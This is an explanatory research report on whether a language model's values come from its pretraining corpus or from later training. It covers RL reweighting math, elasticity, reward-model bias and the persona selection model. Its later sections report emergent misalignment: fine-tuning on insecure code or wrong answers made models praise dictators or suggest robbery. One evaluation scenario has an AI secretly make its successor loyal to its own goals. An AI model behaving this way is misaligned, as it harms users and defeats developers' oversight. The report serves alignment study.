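# Does Pretraining Data Determine a Language Model's Values or Only Supply the Raw Material?

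## How language models are trained and how their values are measured

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a passage. Developers first train the network to predict a very large corpus of text, most of which comes from the web. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which turns it into the kind of assistant used in chat products.

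Once trained, AI assistants tend to favour some positions on issues such as immigration and welfare, and some courses of action when given a choice. Researchers call these tendencies a model's values, and they disagree about where the values come from. The pretraining corpus is an obvious candidate because it contains a vast range of attitudes. Later training is another, since developers design it to shape behaviour.

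### The stages of training

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models, which are among the few whose whole training history outsiders can inspect. The models include an "Instruct" variant, which answers directly, and a "Think" variant, which writes out its reasoning first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe. For the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the recipe is as follows.

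| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code and other general text | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected high-quality text, with much mathematics, code and question answering | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | 3.4 billion tokens (Instruct), 45.4 billion (Think) |
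| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 260,000 pairs (Instruct), 150,000 (Think) |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own outputs, with scores | Prompts only; the model writes the text |

The first three stages all use next-token prediction and produce the base model. Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the responses in example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for changing the model too much from its state before RL.

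Base models and assistants are less distinct than this list implies. The Olmo team included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. A modern base model has therefore already been trained on many examples of an assistant answering a user.

Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages, with roughly 1,700 tokens for every token of supervised fine-tuning in the Instruct model. The difference in computing time is smaller. The larger 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for base training and 9 for post-training. Some of those nine days were spent testing settings and checking results, and many of the jobs used only part of the cluster. But the team then continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors, using about 12% as much processor time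 as pretraining had. None of these shares measures influence on values. A few thousand well-chosen conversations might affect a model's values more than a trillion tokens of web text, or might have very little effect by comparison.

### What next-token prediction rewards

Training needs a number to minimise, and for next-token prediction that number is the cross-entropy loss. For a context s and the token w that actually follows it, the model pays a penalty of −log p(w | s), where p(w | s) is the probability it had given to w. The loss is the average penalty over the corpus:

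L = average over (s, w) of −log p(w | s)

The loss is large for a confident wrong prediction and close to zero for a confident right one. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) restates the well-known result that, for each context, this loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of next tokens and the model's. The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical, so the loss has one minimum, at the true conditional distribution.

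An example with two opinions makes this concrete. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing a certain context continue it with opinion A and 30% with opinion B, and that a single token settles which. If the model gives A the probability q, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), to zero gives q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, so a model that leans too hard towards the majority has a higher loss. The ideal predictor reproduces the 70/30 split rather than adopting the popular opinion.

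An ideal predictor reproduces the split of opinion for the given context, which can differ from the split across the whole corpus. Suppose opinion A appears in 70% of all texts on an issue, and the texts come from two forums. The first forum supplies two-thirds of the texts and favours A 95% of the time. The second supplies the rest and favours A 20% of the time. If the context identifies the forum, an ideal predictor gives A a probability of 0.95 in the first and 0.2 in the second. It gives 0.7 only when the context carries no clue. Pretraining rewards matching these conditional frequencies. When a user asks a chat assistant a question, the relevant frequency is the one for text that looks like an assistant's reply, and a count of opinions across the whole corpus may be a poor guide to it.

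Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it only to the responses, so a model that minimized it perfectly would also reproduce frequencies, in this case those of the example conversations. DPO and RL have different objectives, and neither requires the model to match the frequencies in its training data.

Saunshi and colleagues note that limits on optimisation, data and the network's expressive power keep any practical model from reaching the exact solution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that matching the training distribution perfectly would take a prohibitive amount of data. They argue that training should still produce a weaker property, calibration. In their example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a model systematically overrated some class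 of outputs, scaling down the probabilities of that whole class would lower the loss, and training that has settled at a minimum should already have made such a simple improvement.

Calibration on single tokens would be of limited use here, because people can phrase the same opinion in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration of meaning. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same ("Paris", "It's Paris") and compared the share of the largest group with how often it was correct. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Instruction-tuning with RL disrupted this calibration, and so did asking the model to reason step by step. This is good evidence that base models track frequencies of meanings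 as well as wordings. But the questions had right answers, so whether a base model's spread of *opinions* matches the spread in its corpus needs a separate test.

The way answers are sampled from the model also affects the results. A model with q = 0.7 produces A in 70% of samples if the software draws from its probabilities unchanged, and every time if the software always picks the most likely token. Many studies use a setting between these two, a "temperature" of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution and would raise the 70% to about 77%. Some of a model's apparent tendency to favour the majority can come from this setting alone.

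### Measuring values

Nobody can reliably read a model's values from its parameters, so researchers define them by behaviour. Under this definition, a model's values are its stable tendencies to favour some positions or actions over others, as shown by what it says or chooses. The definition leaves open whether the model wants anything. Researchers commonly use three kinds of measurement.

The most natural method is to ask a model open questions and classify its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in all, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They drew five responses to each question and had another model, GPT-4o, estimate the probability that a response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The average over all the responses on a topic is the tested model's stance distribution,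 for example 0.5 support, 0.4 neutral and 0.1 oppose. The same labelling works on training data, so a dataset and a model can be compared on one scale. The method depends on how accurately the judge model classifies responses. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

With forced-choice questions, researchers don't need a judge of that kind. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 scenarios from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each scenario ends in two possible actions, one aligned with what developers and users want and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI system must design its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. A model's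 score is the rate at which it picks the misaligned action. Agree-or-disagree questionnaires work similarly. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and scored models on each policy area from −1 (always against) to 1 (always for). They scored training documents on the same scale by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total. The 70:30 split from the earlier example would score 0.4, both for the corpus and for an ideal predictor.

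The remaining method reads the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of its written answer. It takes little compute, gives exact values, and suits base models, which may not answer the question when asked to write. But it requires access to the probabilities, and its results can differ from what the model writes. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the two methods on a task unrelated to values, rating general statements about kinds of things. The correlation between written and probability-weighted ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. At the low end of that range, a study could reach somewhat different conclusions depending on which ratings it reported.

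All three methods are least reliable with base models, which are the most important to measure because they show the effect of the corpus before post-training. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question or with a forum thread containing several opinions. Bhatia and colleagues appended "Response:" to each prompt to elicit an answer. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so that their models would learn the format. Even so, an inconsistent score is hard to interpret. It may reflect a real mixture of attitudes inherited from a divided corpus, or a failure to understand the task.

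Wording and the order of options also add noise. Ceron and colleagues put every statement in six forms, including a negation and a reversal, under 12 different instructions, and sampled each combination 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. Tice and colleagues used eight prompt formats, covering both orders of the two actions. Averaging over such variants removes a bias from the score but can also hide the fact that the model has it. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% once both orders were averaged, the same as a model that was evenly divided between the two actions.

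A single answer also gives little evidence of how firmly a model holds to it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) paired propositions to which a model gave nearly the same probability, then challenged both in conversation with the same objections in the same order. The paired propositions differed far more in stability than in probability. If values behave like beliefs in this respect, two models with the same survey score could give different answers once a user objected.

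The most serious gap is between what a model chooses in a written scenario and what it does in practice. In the scenarios of Tice and colleagues, the model reads a description and picks a lettered answer in a single turn, without tools or a long series of earlier steps. Current systems often work for hours as agents, and a model that picks the honest option in a questionnaire might still cut corners forty steps into a difficult task. The scores are best read as evidence of how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, which is what their designers set out to measure.

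### What would count as an answer

"Determine" and "raw material" are loose terms, so this report defines each by what it predicts. The corpus *determines* values if changing it changes the finished model's values, while changing ordinary post-training hardly does. The corpus is *raw material* if it limits which values are possible and later training selects among them. The first definition specifies "ordinary" post-training because a developer who tries hard enough can probably fine-tune a model to argue for almost anything, which would tell us little about where a normal assistant's values come from.

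Two experiments address this question directly. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining corpus, training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on four versions of it and then giving them all identical post-training. Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, which helps explain why such studies are recent and use small models. Bhatia and colleagues varied post-training instead, by fine-tuning the same base models on two different sets of conversations. They explicitly left the contribution of pretraining to future work. Correlations between a corpus and the model trained on it are weaker evidence than either experiment, because the post-training data may have the same slant as the corpus.

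The superficial alignment hypothesis, from research on skills, is similar to the raw-material claim but more precise. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mostly brings them out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the hypothesis measurable, using the length of the shortest program that gets a given level of performance from a given model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough. Getting the best performance from a base model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

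The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and the argument only partly applies to values. Solving mathematics problems takes a great deal of information, so if a tiny addition enables a model to solve them, the model must already have had most of the skill. But a preference takes almost no information to state, so when a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's stance on immigration, it may have selected an attitude that the corpus supplied or created a new one. We can't tell which from the size of the change.

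On one view, the pretraining corpus determines a language model's values. On another, the corpus supplies a range of characters, and later training selects from them. On the third, later training itself creates the values.

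## The view that the training corpus sets a model's values

One argument for this view is that people write about almost everything, so a pretraining corpus contains attitudes expressed in almost every kind of situation, whereas post-training data is far narrower. Tice and colleagues, for example, used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning, covering safety, science, chat and following instructions. When a user raises something that no fine-tuning example resembles, the model has to rely largely on what it learned before fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) argues that the corpus's breadth may be essential for good behaviour to generalise. It describes the usual assistant as the nearest available blend of voices from the corpus, "lightly anchored by post-training". It also cites evidence that training is path-dependent, so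 what a network learns early can affect its behaviour long afterwards. The paper's experiment puts the desired persona into pretraining from the first token.

Post-training also starts from the parameters that pretraining produced. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) calls the representations learned in pretraining the foundation for all later learning. Tice and colleagues reject the assumption that pretraining leaves a "relatively neutral substrate" for later stages to shape, which they tested in experiments with documents about AI behaviour. Some evidence suggests that post-training leaves structure from pretraining in place. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found that its answers became politically balanced, but the internal structure that separates Republican from Democratic text remained.

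These are reasons to expect the corpus to have some influence, but they don't show how much. For reinforcement learning, a formula gives the size of that influence, at least in the ideal case.

### The reweighting formula

Take a fixed prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability the model gives to response y before RL, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward for that response. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

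J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the old one. The number β sets how heavily reward counts against the penalty. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty instead, and so write r/β where this section has β·r.)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

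r(y) − (1/β) (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + β r(y) + constant

and taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model is the old model with each response multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Physicists and control theorists knew this exponential form long before language models existed, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

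Suppose there are two rival answers, A and B. Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp(β [r(A) − r(B)])

If A starts at 10% and B at 90%, the odds of A are 1 to 9. Raising A to 50% means multiplying those odds by 9, so the weighted reward gap, β[r(A) − r(B)], must be ln 9, or about 2.2. If A starts at 1%, the factor is 99 and the gap must be ln 99, or about 4.6.

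| Starting probability of A | Weighted gap needed to reach 50% | Weighted gap needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 9.1 |

The most important case for the corpus view is a reward gap of zero, where both answers earn the same reward and their odds stay unchanged. Much of modern RL rewards things like correct mathematics or working code, and this kind of reward may be the same for two political opinions or two attitudes to risk. In the ideal case, training on it would leave a 90/10 split of opinion at 90/10.

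In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however unlikely the pretrained model was to produce it. The pretrained model therefore shapes the optimal policy only because developers choose to include the penalty.

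There are two more reasons to apply the formula cautiously. First, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many practical algorithms only approximate this objective. Second, RL usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, so π₀ is often a model that post-training has already changed. The formula then preserves that model's values, which may differ from the base model's.

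A style that is in the minority after pretraining can become dominant during RL. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studied small models whose pretraining data contained math solutions in several distinct styles. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one style and 28% in another, but the second style became dominant within the first pass through the RL data. By the formula, the second style needs a weighted gap of only ln(62/28), about 0.8, to draw level. When *Echo Chamber* doubled the first style's share of the pretraining data, that style became dominant instead, even though the model's initial mix of styles was similar. The corpus clearly affected the outcome, and the starting odds alone don't explain how.

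### Elasticity

Supervised fine-tuning needs a separate argument, because an ideal learner would match the example conversations and keep nothing of the corpus in the contexts they cover. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that real models keep a great deal. It defines "elasticity" as the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretrained behaviour under further training. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance makes a pretrained model hard to change, and rebound makes a fine-tuned model return faster the more fine-tuning has changed it.

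In their explanation, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. A program that predicts a token with probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets together saves the most space by fitting the largest one well. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a metropolis that receives a region's resources before the villages do.

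Ji and colleagues' theorem has three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one that disturbs the model afterwards. They claim that as the third grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of those two datasets' sizes. With Olmo 3 Instruct's ratio of roughly 1,700 to 1, the difference would be about three orders of magnitude. They liken the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

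The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The probabilities of responses in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of large values, and the parameters are identical across datasets. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory.
- The datasets are statistically independent. In reality, fine-tuning conversations have a lot in common with web text.
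- The model trains on all three datasets together.

I expect a sceptic to attack the third assumption, since real training goes through the datasets in sequence. During fine-tuning the corpus is no longer there to be compressed, and only its effect on the parameters remains. The theorem doesn't establish that this effect grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The signs are also inconsistent, because Ji and colleagues define their "normalised compression rate" so that a higher value means better compression, but interpret the rise in the theorem as a loss of performance. The proof therefore supports the relative size of the two changes better than their direction.

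Ji and colleagues tested resistance in experiments that don't depend on the proof. They saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial (0.227 against 0.323) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also used different texts, so part of the difference may arise only because the earlier checkpoints' outputs were easier to predict.

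To test for rebound, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, or on safe answers from a safety dataset, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models with the most positive training started with the best scores, fell fastest, and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when DPO replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second stage, and when the negative reviews came first.

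The effect also grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pretraining. The pretraining evidence comes from checkpoints of one model, TinyLlama, at between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens. This is the closest the work comes to testing whether the effect depends on corpus size, but later checkpoints have had more training steps as well as more text, and the comparison can't separate the two.

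More recent work suggests that the corpus is less central to the effect. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found rebound in both directions. Models they had fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour returned to normal after a few steps on benign data, just as safe models quickly became unsafe. This is consistent with models returning to an earlier state. But the researchers also varied the diversity of the safety data while keeping the pretrained model fixed. Models trained on narrow, repetitive examples lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. So the strength of the rebound depends partly on how developers fine-tune the model.

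Huang and colleagues also reversed models' safety training until the scores matched the original baseline, then trained the models on the safety data again. Models that had earlier received more safety training relearned faster, so that training had left a trace that the scores didn't measure. If elasticity were only a return to the pretrained state, models at the same baseline should have relearned at the same rate.

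### Inherited values in reward models

The most detailed evidence of inheritance concerns reward models, the networks that supply r(y) in many RL pipelines. Developers usually build one by training an existing language model on pairs of responses to give the preferred response a higher score. In principle, the reward model should represent the preferences in that data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma.

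Christian and colleagues wrote 54 prompts that ask for a single word. Half were positive, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst thing. Each reward model scored a long list of possible answers, which the researchers then ranked. They used a psychological dictionary to pick out words about agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

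On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts the pattern reversed, which suggests that the rankings reflect more than a general preference for certain words. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect by the usual convention. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models also favoured moral words about authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based models favoured those about care, loyalty and sanctity.

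Both families score communion words highly, so calling one individualist and the other communal would exaggerate the difference, which is in how many agency words also score highly. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words. The contrast is clearest at the top of the list. In earlier work by the same group, which included two reward models from one developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love".

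Christian and colleagues then checked whether the difference existed before instruction tuning. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same pattern in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. They also used the reweighting formula to compare models directly. If training multiplies π₀ by exp(β r), then the logarithm of the ratio between any two models' probabilities acts, up to scale and a constant, as a reward that would turn one into the other. They weighted this quantity by the models' average probability for each token, so that tokens neither model would produce didn't dominate. For the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models from the two families,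 and the gap generally grew with model size.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then leveled off without closing. Using more data reduced the gap, while changing the data's source had little effect. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to offset the difference between the two families.

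Two more results suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen had an even stronger preference for communion than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two remained after about 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, and it may also have preserved the model's biases.

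These findings affect both factors in the formula. The KL penalty keeps the new model close to π₀, and the reward may carry over attitudes from the language model it was built from. If a developer builds the new model and the reward model from the same family, the two factors can push in the same direction, and the reward may partly repeat the base model's attitudes instead of correcting them.

However, the measurements use single words, so they reveal little about how a reward model would judge a long answer to a moral question, though the earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses. The training runs also began from instruction-tuned models, so the initial gap could include the effects of Meta's and Google's own post-training. Comparing the pretrained versions shows that some of the difference existed before post-training, but not how much of the reward models' gap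 comes from pretraining.

### From the base model to the corpus

This is good evidence that a finished model inherits something from its base model. The corpus view makes the stronger claim that what it inherits comes from the attitudes in the text. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, tokenisation, data order and filtering as well as in the content of their corpora. Christian and colleagues did not measure how often either corpus praises freedom or love, so their results can't show that a difference in frequency caused the difference in values.

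A swapping experiment has the same limitation. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge a treatment differently when its "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, and the same was true of Llama 2 and Mistral. The groups were only weakly separated, though. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the score was 0.10 when models were grouped by pretraining and 0.03 when they were grouped by instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, but they leave open which part of it is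 responsible, such as corpus composition, tokenisation, filtering or sampling.

Synthetic data makes the attribution harder. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A preference in the base model could therefore have come from an earlier model's post-training. It would still have reached the new model through the corpus, but would tell us little about the attitudes of people who write on the web. The paper also found that misleading cues that swayed post-trained models almost never swayed their base versions. The base models already had traces of the relevant internal direction, which post-training made three to five times stronger. A tendency can evidently begin in pretraining but hardly affect behaviour until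 later training strengthens it.

Experiments that change only the corpus, like those of Tice and colleagues with text about AI, can better show whether the text itself is responsible for a model's values. Even correlations between a corpus's political slant and its model's answers bear more directly on the claim than comparisons between model families do.

Even if the corpus sets the starting odds, enough reward can outweigh them. The gap required grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. An answer that starts at one in a million needs a weighted gap of about 13.8 to reach 50%, only three times what an answer at one in a hundred needs. The bigger obstacle for the rarer answer in practice is that RL reinforces responses the model produces, and the model might never produce this one during training. But a developer who wants that answer can first include it in supervised fine-tuning,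 which raises its probability before RL begins. The 100,000 preference pairs that offset the difference between Llama and Gemma are also well within ordinary practice, since the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe uses 260,000 for DPO. The corpus is most likely to decide a model's values on questions where the developers' examples and rewards don't favour either side.

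## The view that pretraining supplies characters and later training selects one

The reweighting formula adjusts the probability of each response separately, according to its reward. But people's traits are correlated. Someone who writes careful code probably also gives careful medical advice, and a good predictor of text has to learn such regularities. On the repertoire view, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and later training makes one kind of character more probable than the rest. The model also takes on that character's other attitudes, including ones that no example in later training mentioned.

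Jacob Andreas gave an early version of this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argued that a model trained on text by people with different beliefs and goals learns to infer these from context, because doing so helps it predict the text. "Simulators", an essay published the same year under the name janus, distinguishes the model from the many characters it can produce. In "Role Play with Large Language Models", Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot as playing a part that becomes more definite as the conversation goes on. In "the void" (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that this part was badly underwritten, because researchers invented the AI assistant as a character before any such assistant existed, so the corpus contained little about what it was like.

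Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) bring these ideas together in *The Persona Selection Model* and do not claim that the ideas are original. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### What the theory claims

A persona, in this theory, is a character that a language model can simulate, and the Assistant is the character whose lines the model writes in a chat. The persona selection model makes four claims:

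1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, which includes various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like.
2. Each post-training example acts as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's response gain weight, and those that predicted something else lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given conversation.
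4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains everything a system does. They accept that post-training can teach new capabilities, such as the syntax for calling software tools, which no persona in the corpus knows. In their account, the model learns that the Assistant knows this syntax. They also don't think the Assistant is one consistent character. A long prompt full of examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can get a model to comply with the next one. A model can also drop the character altogether or simulate it badly.

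### The theory as a mixture

Marks and colleagues state the theory in words, but it has a simple mathematical form. Let x be a prompt, y a response and k a persona. The probability of the response is a weighted average over personas:

p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) p(y | x, k)

The weight p(k | x) is the persona's probability given the prompt, and p(y | x, k) is the probability that this persona would give the response. Training on the pair (x, y) then updates each weight by Bayes' rule:

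new weight of k = p(k | x) p(y | x, k) / p(y | x)

A persona gains weight if it was more likely than average to give that response.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 95% chance of being a helpful character, 4.9% of being a careless one and 0.1% of being a malicious one. These characters have a 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9 chance, respectively, of answering an ordinary coding request with insecure code. After one example of insecure code, multiplying each character's initial probability by its chance of writing such code gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, 0.049 × 0.3 = 0.0147 and 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0251, gives the new weights.

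| Examples of insecure code | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 58.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 64.4% | 35.5% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.08% | 99.9% |

The careless persona leads after one example because it started out 49 times as common as the malicious one. But each example triples the malicious persona's odds against the careless one (0.9/0.3 = 3), so the malicious persona leads by the fourth. A persona that is rare in the corpus can therefore dominate after later training. If the malicious persona had started at one in a million, it would still have led by the tenth example. Only a persona that starts with a weight of exactly zero can never gain any, and in that sense the corpus limits what later training can select.

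Unlike the reweighting formula, the mixture predicts changes in behavior on topics unlike those in the training examples. If the malicious persona that writes insecure code also gives cruel advice about marriage, training on ten examples of insecure code makes such advice more likely.

Training on code leaves a model's split of opinion on immigration unchanged if the personas on both sides write equally good code, just as a reward gap of zero would. But if careful programmers in the corpus happened to favour one side, training on careful code would move the model towards that side.

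Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues judge the literal reading, that fine-tuning simply conditions the pretrained predictor on new evidence, to be somewhat too strong. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that traits come in bundles is an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code, which they called "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers in this experiment as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what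 sort of person would insert vulnerabilities into someone else's code. Such a person might be malicious, subversive or generally sarcastic, and the training makes all these traits more probable for the Assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and they did so in all eight areas. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance answers suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar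 degree, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they take the result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". RL made the version of o3-mini without safety training substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one, which fits the earlier point that RL can only reinforce what a model already produces.

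Some related results don't involve harm. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38. The persona account explains this easily, since most people who used those names lived at that time.

The mixture predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. In the illustration, the malicious persona would be nearly certain after thousands of insecure examples, yet Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only a minority of the time. The effect is also easier to reverse than the mixture predicts. In the illustration, each insecure example multiplies the malicious persona's odds against the helpful one by 90, and each secure example divides them by 9.9 (0.99/0.1), so undoing 6,000 insecure examples would take nearly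 12,000 secure ones, but Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 benign samples. Evidently, either similar examples don't count as independent evidence, or fine-tuning hides the helpful persona without making it improbable.

Emergent misalignment also varies between models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced it in all four open models they tried, which gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. But Nadaf cites other recent work that mostly failed to reproduce it in open models.

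### When the prompt requests the bad code

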